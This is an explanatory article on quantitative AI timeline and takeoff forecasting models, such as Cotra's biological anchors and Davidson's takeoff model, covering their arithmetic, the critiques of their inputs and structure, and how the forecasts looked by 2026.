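# Critiques and revisions of quantitative AI forecasting models

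## The six models and the quantities they calculate

A quantitative AI forecasting model is a set of equations that uses assumptions about computing power, research and the economy to calculate when AI will reach some level of ability or how much it will affect the economy. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, based on the computing speed of the brain, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 2020 several forecasters have published their full calculations, so readers can change any number they doubt and rerun the model.

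Six of these models have drawn much of the criticism. Ajeya Cotra wrote the first, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. She used the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson also accounted for the effect of AI on AI research and asked how fast the change would be once it began. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to productivity over ten years, but gave no date for transformative AI.

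The other three date from 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured the length of tasks that AI can complete and projected the trend forward. Epoch AI, a research institute, built GATE, which simulates AI development and the economy together. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a timelines model in support of *AI 2027*, its scenario of how AI might overtake people within a few years.

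| Model | Question | Main inputs | First headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra, 2020) | When might a developer be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model? | Computation required; progress in algorithms; price of computing; willingness to spend | Median of about 2050 |
| Takeoff model (Davidson for Open Philanthropy, 2023) | How long from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them? | Computation required for each of the two levels; research spending; speed-up from AI | Median of about 3 years |
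| Task-based estimate (Acemoglu, 2024) | How much will AI raise total factor productivity, the output per combined unit of labour and capital? | Share of tasks affected; average cost saving on those tasks | At most about 0.7% over ten years |
| Time horizon trend (METR, 2025) | How fast is the length of task that AI can complete growing? | Time skilled humans need for each task; success rates of successive AI models | Doubling about every seven months; month-long software tasks within five years |
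| GATE (Epoch AI, 2025) | How will AI investment, automation and economic growth drive one another? | Computation required; investment; returns to research; ease of replacing labour with AI | AGI in 2034 at median settings |
| AI 2027 timelines model (AI Futures Project, 2025) | When will AI do all the coding of a leading AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply (a "superhuman coder")? | METR's trend; task length required; speed-up from AI | Medians of 2027 to 2028 |

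AGI in the table means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as human professionals. The dates for GATE and the AI 2027 model come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which describes the AI 2027 model's successor. Published accounts of the older models differ by a few years. For example, sources give Cotra's median as 2050, 2052 or 2053. In a 2022 summary of her report, Epoch AI gives 2052 as the calculated figure and explains that she rounded it to 2050 to avoid false precision.

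### Compute, algorithms and growth

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its answers improve. The arithmetic operations this takes, called FLOP, are the model's training compute. GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander's look back at Cotra's forecast. Forecasters compare quantities this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10²⁵ is two orders of magnitude more than 10²³.

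Researchers also find better methods, after which the same performance costs less compute. This is algorithmic progress. Physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained in this way is effective compute. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP spent with the software of 2025 might do the work of ten spent with the software of 2020, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would count as 10²⁶. He writes the quantity as a product:

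effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

Effective compute is the product of three factors, so its yearly growth is the product of their yearly growth. If spending doubles in a year while hardware and software each improve by 40%, effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 1.4, or nearly four. Forecasters often state such a rate as a doubling time. Growth of 3.6 times a year means doubling every 6.5 months, and growth of 10.7 times a year means doubling every 3.5 months.

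The anchors and takeoff models assume that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous amount, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that better software only lowers that amount. This is a large assumption, and Davidson states it openly. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea that no amount of compute can replace will not accept the scale on which these models measure progress.

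### A toy forecast

The timeline models all estimate the time remaining by taking the gap between the level AI must reach and the level it has already reached, then dividing that gap by the rate of growth.

years to go = log₁₀(required level ÷ present level) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

As an example, a forecast could start in 2020, with GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP as the present level. The required level could be 10³⁶ FLOP, the median Davidson gives in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a post about his report. The growth factor could be 3.6 a year, which Alexander calculates is what Cotra and Davidson expected. The distance is then 13 orders of magnitude and the speed is 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, so AI reaches the required level after a little over 23 years, in 2043. Davidson's median year for AGI is also 2043, but that is a coincidence, because growth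 in his model speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

Now change one input at a time.

| Input changed | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 2043 |
| Present level ten times higher (10²⁴) | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Required level ten times lower (10³⁵) | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Required level of 10³¹ | 14.4 | 2034 |
| Required level of 10³⁸ | 27.0 | 2047 |
| Growth of 10.7 times a year | 12.6 | 2033 |

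A tenfold error in either level shifts the date by less than two years. Tripling the yearly growth factor brings the date forward by almost eleven years, because an error in growth compounds every year until the two levels meet. The required level would have to be a million times lower to bring the date forward by as much.

That comparison slightly understates the importance of the required level, which nobody knows to within a factor of a million either. The values of 10³¹ and 10³⁸ in the table are roughly the ends of the range that Cotra gave for her most heavily weighted group of hypotheses, and they lead to dates 13 years apart. So there was good reason beforehand to argue about both the required level and growth. Growth turned out to be the input that was badly wrong, as Alexander shows by comparing the expected 3.6 with a measured 10.7. He also reports that dropping all of Cotra's anchors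 except the most plausible one barely changes her model's estimate, because the high and low ones cancel out.

The same calculation works when the scale is a time horizon, meaning the length of tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) sets the required level at one-month tasks with 80% reliability, assumes a doubling every 170 days, and gets four years. Four years contain about 8.6 doublings, a nearly 390-fold increase. If a working month is 167 hours, the starting point must have been around 26 minutes. Raising the required level from a month of work to a year would add only 3.6 doublings, or some 20 months. The author was not very confident about extrapolating that far, mainly because growth in compute might slow and the trend might also steepen.

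### Medians, best guesses and story dates

The toy forecast has a single value for each input. A Monte Carlo simulation instead gives each uncertain input a range, draws a random number from every range, runs the model and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 such runs of Davidson's model, which Epoch's staff turned into code. Takeoff here means the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate them all. It lasted 0.8 years or less in a tenth of the runs and 12.5 years or more in another tenth. The median was 2.9 years, meaning that half the runs were shorter.

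A median can differ from the result of a run that sets every input to its best guess. Davidson's best-guess run gave a takeoff of five years, and he gives two reasons why his median is shorter. First, some combinations of inputs are impossible. The gap between 20% automation and AGI cannot be huge if AGI needs little compute, and excluding such combinations shrinks the typical gap and lowers the median to about four years. Second, AI research may be easier to automate than other work, and allowing for this lowers the median by roughly another year.

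The median of Cotra's distribution is later than its single most likely year because the distribution has a long tail. It put about 8% of the probability before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, which leaves more than a fifth for after 2100 or never. A median of 2050 also doesn't show how much probability the model gave to the near term, which Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls as roughly 15% by 2036.

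A scenario adds another kind of date. *AI 2027* had to place events in particular years to tell its story, and readers can easily mistake those years for the forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, had a model that gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 after he allowed for things the model left out. Anyone asking whether "the forecast" was wrong has to specify which of these dates they mean.

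### Where a forecast can go wrong

The simplest fault is a wrong input value. Running the model with other values shows how much an input affects the result, but not which value is right. Someone has to measure the input to find that out, and because measurements can mislead, critics also examine the data behind them. Some inputs are hard to measure directly, such as the compute that AGI will need or the share of tasks that AI will affect ten years from now. For these, a critic can offer a rival calibration, choosing different values and defending them with other evidence.

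A model's structure is which influences its equations include and how they combine. Davidson's calculations show that structure can greatly affect the result. His simplest version has a gap of four orders of magnitude and an average speed of half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. He then revised the structure while keeping the gap the same. A more careful treatment of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthened takeoff to about 12 years, and letting AI speed up research and the economy then shortened it to about five.

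The shape of a growth curve is also structural. If each doubling in the Redwood calculation took 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), the four years would shrink to about 2.8. If a model lacks such a feature, trying new input values will never reveal the omission, but an argument from principle can. So can comparing the model's economy with the actual one, or running the model backwards to see whether it reproduces the known past (a backcast).

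A model's code can calculate something other than what its written description says and still produce a plausible date. General arguments and better data are unlikely to expose such a mistake, so someone has to read the code, or rebuild it from the description and compare the results. Forecasters know about this risk. When Cotra released her model in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the report might well contain errors and that many inputs were still loose.

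Finally, people may draw a wrong claim from a sound calculation. Cotra's model estimates when enough compute will become affordable for one route to transformative AI, which is training a single very large model with improved versions of 2020 methods. It doesn't estimate whether anyone will then build transformative AI. She thought her model overstated the chance of an early arrival, because of obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance of a later one, because researchers would by then have found other routes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific weaknesses he had heard people raise but still found the method useful for setting bounds on timelines, as he argued in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. A critic can find this kind of error without new data, by carefully comparing what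 the model calculates with what people have written about it.

### How the models build on one another

Faults can also pass from one model to the next. Davidson built on Cotra's model and kept her brain-based distribution for the compute that AGI requires. His median year for AGI is ten years earlier than hers because he allowed for more spending and for AI's help with research, and because plentiful compute for running AI could bring full automation sooner. GATE sets its compute requirement by the same method. The AI 2027 timelines model starts from METR's trend instead, and adds AI's effect on research and the chance that doubling times get shorter. Acemoglu's estimate uses neither the brain nor METR's trend. A flaw in METR's measurements would therefore weaken two of the six models, and a flaw in the brain-based method would weaken three.

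## Arguments against dating AGI from the computing power of the brain

Critics of the biological anchors model objected to its method years before anyone could check most of its inputs. Cotra had started with the computing power of the human brain and used a series of estimates to arrive at a year for AGI. The critics disagreed with one another about which step was wrong.

### From a brain to an amount of compute

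Cotra's central estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, since 2020 designs were probably cruder than the brain's. If it resembled the neural networks of the time, it would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

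The cost of training it is the product of three terms:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

A second of experience is the time the model takes to do what a person does in one second. Cotra estimates that the number of data points grows with the size of the model as 1,700 × parameters^0.8, based on how existing systems scaled. The middle term, the effective horizon length, is how long a model must act before its trainers can tell a good attempt from a bad one. This is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be years for a research project.

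Her small example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second. The formula implies that training it would take about 65 billion data points, each an hour long, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost $200 million at 2020 prices, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

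Horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and split the range into three hypotheses with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. A long horizon might be necessary because a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection tuned that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so trainers might need trials of similar length to select for it. A short horizon might be enough because people can reward the intermediate steps of a long task, and skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota beat human players after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game takes twenty minutes.

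Three more hypotheses also draw on biology. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds it takes to reach the age of 32. Cotra then raises the result a thousandfold, partly because machines need much more data than people (GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text). The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized running compute and the long horizon but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The evolution anchor assumes that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any moment over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with the nervous system of a nematode worm doing 10⁴ FLOP per second.

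| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷ (10²⁸ after removing amounts already tried) | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

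Other accounts give larger numbers for evolution. Alexander has 10⁴⁵, for example, but Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹.

The weights are her judgements, though she adjusted them for one piece of evidence. DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the game StarCraft using about 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of around a million dollars. She reasoned that if that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, so she ruled out smaller amounts and discounted amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. She had little other evidence. She estimated an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough, but could see how someone else might say a third.

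### From an amount of compute to 2050

The other half of the model forecasts what developers will be able to afford. Hadshar lists Cotra's assumptions in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and doubles about every two years until 2040. After that it stays near 1% of the output of the largest national economy, which grows by 3% a year. Cotra took the 1% share from the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Better algorithms halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

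A rough calculation of how these combine assumes that the American economy was $21 trillion in 2020 and that the computing power algorithms need for a given task halves every three years.

| Factor | 2020 | 2050 | Growth in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on the largest run | 1 million | 500 billion | 5.7 |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 |
| Software quality | 1 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
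| Effective compute | 10²³ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 12.3 |

By 2050, then, a developer could afford the equivalent of 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon hypotheses, which together have 65% of the weight, but far less than the medians of the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses. Each hypothesis covers a wide range of values, so a good part of the 65% would still require more computation than this, and a smaller part of the weight on the other two would require less. Cotra's full calculation gives a probability of a little under one half that the computation affordable in 2050 would be enough, hence her median of about 2050. She also published cautious and aggressive settings, with medians of 2090 and 2040.

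### Yudkowsky's case against the whole approach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, replied in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. It is a long dialogue with imagined opponents, one of whom speaks for Open Philanthropy. Taken out of that form, the argument goes roughly like this:

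1. Earlier attempts to date AGI from biology failed.
2. Brains, evolution and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one of them needs is no guide to the amount another needs.
3. Researchers will probably reach AGI by a new method before the brute-force route becomes affordable.
4. So a date calculated from biology is not evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Yudkowsky didn't think AGI was far off. Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, mentions that Yudkowsky had, not entirely seriously, given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

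Yudkowsky cites two earlier estimates as precedents. Moravec counted the computation in one brain but overlooked that a brain has to learn, and an unnamed person around 2006 counted the computation in all of evolution. Yudkowsky also cites a half-joking law, credited to the writer Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fits that law.

Yudkowsky's list is a small sample, and it is less convincing now than when he made it. Karnofsky replied that Moravec had come impressively close for someone writing in 1988, when most people thought the matter not worth considering. Anyone who expected AGI soon, as Yudkowsky did, ought to agree. The list also leaves out Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, each predicted around the year 2000 that AGI would come in the late 2020s. Both had reasoned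 from the growth of computing power, and in 2026 that date does not look like a failure.

The claim about computation is much stronger. Yudkowsky notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, and he argues that FLOP should be treated no differently. Karnofsky replied that he would take watts seriously if AI systems had improved steadily as they used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at about the wattage of an insect. He thought compute had a record of that kind by 2020. This seems right, but it justifies measuring progress in compute without showing that the brain's total is the right target.

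The objection is stronger against some anchors than others. The evolution and lifetime anchors compare the computation biology used for learning with the computation machines will use, which is the comparison Yudkowsky rejects, but they have only 15% of the weight. The three anchors based on brain-sized networks have 65%. They take the size of the model from biology, and the long-horizon anchor also takes the length of a generation, but their data requirements come from machine learning experiments. An error in the size of the brain is still magnified, because a larger model also needs more data. If the brain estimate is ten times too high, the estimate of training computation is nearly a hundred times too high. At the pace in the table above, that moves the date by four or five years.

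Yudkowsky also reluctantly offered a biological comparison of his own. In Alexander's summary, he placed the computation needed for training somewhere between that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that of a human childhood, in which a capable mind learns as much as it can from experience. New methods would move AI from the evolutionary end towards the childhood end. This concedes a little to the biological approach, since it uses biology to set two limits. But Cotra's figures for those limits are 10⁴¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and a range of seventeen orders of magnitude rules out very little.

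If AGI came by 2040, Yudkowsky expected it to come from a method that nobody yet knew. His imagined Open Philanthropy speaker objects that the model already includes a term for algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky replies that a term which halves the computation required every two or three years describes steady improvement in one method, not its replacement by another. He also guessed that the exact GPT design, if scaled up, would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

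### Whether a bound is an answer

Karnofsky thought most of this was aimed at a claim Cotra hadn't made. His reading, set out earlier on Cold Takes, was that she had calculated when one expensive route to AGI would become affordable. On that reading, her date is a soft upper bound, and the prospect of new methods is a reason to expect AGI sooner, because someone may find a cheaper route first.

The logic is easier to check in symbols. Let A be the year in which the compute for the expensive route becomes affordable, and T the year in which transformative AI arrives. If somebody always builds the system as soon as it is affordable, and other routes can only be quicker, then T is never later than A. It follows that

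P(T ≤ 2050) ≥ P(A ≤ 2050) ≈ 0.46

and that the median of T is no later than the median of A. This disposes of the inference from "new methods will come first" to "the date is uninformative". A new method would make 2050 too late, and a date that is too late by an unknown amount still limits how late the median can be.

The distinction between bounding and pinpointing does not answer Yudkowsky's other objection, that the expensive route may not work at all. If a scaled-up network levels off short of AGI, the date it becomes affordable does not bound when AGI will arrive. Karnofsky quoted this objection and replied that he didn't think the exact GPT design would be enough, but that something not too far from it, with decades of further invention, was a strong contender. Yudkowsky had called the assumption that this route would work tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky called it tentative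 and probably true. They disagreed about an empirical question, whether the methods of 2020 would keep scaling.

Cotra offered the model's result as a rough central estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, but Karnofsky defended it as a soft upper bound. The same date can't be both, because AGI has an even chance of arriving after a central estimate but should probably arrive before an upper bound.

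The inequality is partly compatible with treating 2050 as a central estimate, because an upper bound on the *median* is weaker than a latest plausible date. The medians of T and A could coincide if the reasons for T to come before A were exactly as strong as the reasons for it to come after. Cotra more or less believed this, since she expected near-term obstacles and later shortcuts roughly to cancel out. But if delays are possible, T can be later than A and the inequality no longer holds, so calling 2050 a central estimate means giving up the assumption that made it a bound.

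Karnofsky's median for transformative AI at the time was around 2060, ten years after the date he was defending as a soft upper bound. He explained that he shifted his estimates later on general grounds, because the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts something so dramatic. That is a reasonable habit, but it meant the bound did little to constrain his forecast. It would have been clearer to give separate dates for when the compute becomes affordable and when the technology arrives, and to write down the adjustments between them.

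### Lin's doubts about scaling and evolution

Jennifer Lin's 2022 review of the model challenges an assumption that both Cotra and Karnofsky need, giving reasons to doubt that the architectures of 2022 (the basic layouts of the networks) would ever scale to AGI. Yudkowsky had a similar doubt but was confident that something better would turn up soon. Without that confidence, the doubt is a reason to expect AGI later.

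Cotra had considered that training might get stuck on a poor solution, or that the task might need a model far larger than the brain, but she saw no strong reason to be confident of either. By her scale, the models of 2020 should have been less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which did not seem obviously wrong to her. They were bad at learning new skills, but that could have been because they were small. This is weak evidence because language models are hard to compare with animals, so the 80% probability she gave to the long-horizon amount of training computation or less being enough is mostly a prior.

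This prior also affects the forecast substantially. If a reader persuaded by Lin sets it at one-third, which Cotra herself thought defensible, and shrinks the weights of those hypotheses in proportion, the chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 drops from a little under one half to about a fifth, and the median moves beyond 2100. No reasonable adjustment to the brain estimate changes the forecast as much.

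The evolution anchor was supposed to limit such doubts. Evolution produced human intelligence using something like 10⁴¹ FLOP, and engineers should be able to do at least as well, if only by imitating it. Cotra therefore put a 90% probability on this amount or less being enough. Lin objects that engineers can't repeat a search without knowing what to search through, and nobody can write down a space of possible programs that contains an AGI and that a computer can search efficiently. Karnofsky had argued that humans can surely use computation as intelligently as evolution did, but his argument is about the efficiency of the search and doesn't answer Lin's objection that nobody knows how to set it up.

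Cotra's 90% supports Lin on a close reading, because it is conditional on developers having the data and training environments they need. Evolution's environment was an entire planet, with weather, predators and other minds, and the 10⁴¹ covers only the nervous systems. Simulating enough of the rest might take far more computation. The 10⁴¹ also covers only one run, which succeeded. If intelligence is a rare outcome, most runs would fail, and we would not see the failures because observers exist only where a run succeeded. However, Cotra points out that evolution was wasteful. Its populations were far larger than a deliberate search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. AlphaStar used less computation than the ancestral animals in her estimate did in a single second, and it was plainly better at StarCraft than an early jellyfish would have been. These are good reasons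 to think 10⁴¹ is more than anyone will need, but they don't show that anyone could put that much computation to use.

### Nostalgebraist's objection about hardware

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued, according to Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, that the model essentially rests on one assumption, that Moore's Law (the long-running fall in the price of computing) will continue indefinitely. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of computing, even enough to simulate 500 million years of evolution, and the biological anchors only determine how long that will take.

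By a rough calculation from the table of growth factors, effective compute in 2050 would be 5 × 10³¹ FLOP instead of 2 × 10³⁵ if the price of compute stayed at its 2020 level. That is more than the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, which together have a quarter of the weight, but less than the medians of all the others. The forecast therefore depends heavily on cheaper hardware, although spending contributes more growth up to 2050, at 5.7 orders of magnitude against 3.6. The objection is stronger later in the century, when spending can grow only as fast as the economy and nearly all other growth has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

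Cotra's model also gives later dates when it uses superforecasters' estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier prediction contests. About thirty of them answered each question that corresponds to one of Cotra's inputs. They expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put their median answers into the model without changing Cotra's anchors, the chance of affordable compute by 2050 fell to about 20%, and the median date moved to around 2090. Most of the difference came from hardware prices and spending, with spending contributing more.

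So assumptions that have nothing to do with the brain moved the forecast by forty years. But the 2090 date is no improvement on Cotra's, because the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and developers had already spent more than that by 2023.

### The arguments in 2026

When Alexander returned to the dispute in February 2026, he found that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. He compares what Yudkowsky seemed to expect to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build by 1920. Nothing comparable had happened in AI since Cotra wrote. The closest development was the arrival around 2024 of models that do more computation while answering, which let them complete longer tasks, but Alexander thinks this was too small a change to count. The evidence against Yudkowsky's guess about GPT is stronger. Developers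 have changed the design and training since GPT-3, so nobody has tested the exact method he described, but its close descendants have far surpassed GPT-3 and the scaling laws have mostly held.

Alexander nonetheless gives him credit for arguing that AGI would come before 2050 whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly. If deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, someone would find a better method in the meantime. Deep learning now appears to be succeeding quickly, and Alexander judges the reasoning "basically on the mark".

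This is a fair judgment of Yudkowsky's dates but a rather generous one of his essay, whose main claim was that calculations of this type do not "bind upon reality". Alexander attributes most of Cotra's error to a single input, the rate of algorithmic progress, and with corrected growth rates the same framework gives a date near 2030. If the framework's central quantity had no connection with the arrival of AGI, better inputs shouldn't have improved the forecast. This test is incomplete because AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote. He was comparing the corrected date with forecasters' current expectations, which may not be independent of Cotra's work, since some of those forecasters learned to think about the subject from her.

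Karnofsky's reading has held up well. If AGI arrives in the next decade or so, 2050 will have been a good upper bound but a poor central estimate. The reason is one he didn't emphasise: he expected a surprise to come from a route that needed less computing power, but developers moved along the expected route much faster. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

Lin's doubt about architectures has weakened, since four more years of scaling have not run into the limit. This doesn't refute it, because the systems of 2026 add a good deal to the architectures of 2022, and a sceptic can attribute the progress to those additions. The doubt about evolution stands, but it no longer matters much to anyone's dates because nobody plans to reach AGI by using 10⁴¹ FLOP.

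Cotra's training horizon is the length of experience behind each data point in training, while METR measures the length of task a finished model can complete. The two can differ enormously. Alexander conflates them when he argues that METR's measurements rule out the anchor based on seconds, on the grounds that AI can already do tasks that take people hours and still isn't AGI. Language models get much of their training from predicting the next word, where the horizon is about a second. If such models can go on to do hours of skilled work, that is some evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis and the transfer of skills that Cotra described, though it is not conclusive, because developers now also train models on longer tasks.

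Nostalgebraist's complaint about Moore's Law is partly right. Alexander never quite understood it, and treats Moore's Law as one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth. That comparison understates the risk to the model, because meteor strikes are rare, while Cotra herself considered her hardware forecast solid only until about 2040 and named it as the estimate most likely to be knowably wrong. Still, hardware prices have kept falling, and AGI now seems likely to arrive before they stop.

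Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was right more generally that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers that its author barely looked into. Nostalgebraist's secondary example was the forecast of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had said she spent less time on than any other main component. She also entered it, like the price of compute, as a fixed rate with no range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this in 2022 as a source of overconfidence. The anchors, which critics spent most of their effort on, had distributions many orders of magnitude wide, but the model's stated uncertainty left out the growth rates, including the one that turned out to be most wrong.

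## Running the 2023 takeoff model at other settings

Davidson's takeoff model calculates algorithmic progress and the price of computing from the amount of research that people and AI systems do, whereas Cotra used fixed rates for both. Epoch AI's web version lets anyone change the model's sixteen main inputs and about fifty minor ones. Several critics changed them and got some results that looked wrong.

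### From automated tasks to faster research

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI with 2020 methods would take 10³⁶ FLOP, and that training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10³² FLOP. He calls the ratio of these numbers the effective FLOP gap, which is 10,000 here. AI that could do 20% of the tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy if companies used it wherever it was profitable.

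In each small time step of the simulation, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can automate. That share affects how much research gets done on software and chips and how fast the economy grows, which in turn determine the size of the next training run. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on research yields roughly 1.25 doublings of software quality for software, and roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar for chips. Investment accelerates at a point he calls "wake-up", when AI can automate 6% of tasks and investors notice its value.

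A simplified version of the model shows why automation shortens takeoff so much. Suppose the tasks are evenly spread across the gap, and let x be the share that people still do. As x falls, people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, so research goes at least 1/x times as fast. Going from x = 0.8 to x = 0 would take 0.8 units of time without this speedup. With a speedup of exactly 1/x, it takes the integral of x from 0 to 0.8, which is 0.8²/2 = 0.32, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. In Davidson's full simulation, the best-guess takeoff falls by the same factor, from 12 years to about five.

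Full automation arrives in 2044 in the best-guess run Davidson describes, but critics who used the web version report 2040. The difference probably comes from an option that lets developers make up for a smaller training run by having the AI spend longer on each task. Davidson estimates that this option brings AGI forward by about five years.

### How wide the gap is

Nobody has measured the gap, and Davidson thinks it could be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude. One clue he uses is that GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. He guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Another clue is that people with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average. If that relationship held for a brain ten times larger, it would add 120 points. A model ten times larger needs about a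 hundred times more training compute, so this suggests a gap of only two orders of magnitude.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an early reader of the draft objected that much of this evidence measures the wrong thing. The gap is the distance between the paid tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. AI had already passed the best humans in some skills while barely starting on others, so the range of human ability within one skill is a poor guide to the distance between skills. The reviewer thought IQ could at best give a minimum for the gap, and that Davidson should use the largest of several minimums instead of averaging them. Some language benchmarks seem to need 10,000 times more training than others, so the gap should be at least four orders of magnitude. Tasks that AI has to learn by trial and error might add another four.

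This is a good argument, and on its own it implies a slower takeoff. The reviewer still expected AGI sooner than Davidson did, because of new techniques that Davidson's model cannot represent, such as having a language model write out its reasoning.

The reviewer also doubted the formula for effective compute, which treats better software as a fixed multiplier on every FLOP. In one set of experiments, the advantage of transformers (the design behind current language models) over an older design grew with compute. To match a transformer, the older design needed the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.18, with compute measured relative to the point where the two performed equally. Over the twelve orders of magnitude between the training runs of the time and 10³⁶ FLOP, the extra 0.18 multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 150. A user can approximate this by entering faster software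 progress, but the bonus would still not grow with the size of the training run.

### Why harder AGI brought earlier automation

One critic tested a change that should not have affected the near term. Suppose someone decides that full automation is a thousand times harder than they had thought, perhaps because the last tasks need a lot of trial-and-error training, but keeps their estimate for the first 20%. In the web version, this means raising the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier.

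The critic found the explanation in the code, which fills in every other level of automation by a fixed rule. It divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale, then places 10% automation one and a half steps below the 20% level and 5% automation two and a half steps below it. A wider gap makes each step longer, so it also moves the 10% and 5% levels further below the 20% level.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Orders of magnitude of FLOP, original settings | After the change |
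|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 |

AI that can do 5% of tasks becomes almost twelve times cheaper to train, although the user did not intend to change that. The critic rewrote the rule so that the training cost for every level below 20% is a fixed fraction of the cost for 20%. Under the new rule, the same change does not affect when wake-up occurs, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

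The critic then tried the opposite case, in which some trick carries AI almost directly from 20% to 100%. In Davidson's code, this assumption delays wake-up by three years and brings AGI forward by just over a year. In the rewritten code, it brings AGI forward by 3.4 years and doesn't change the date of wake-up.

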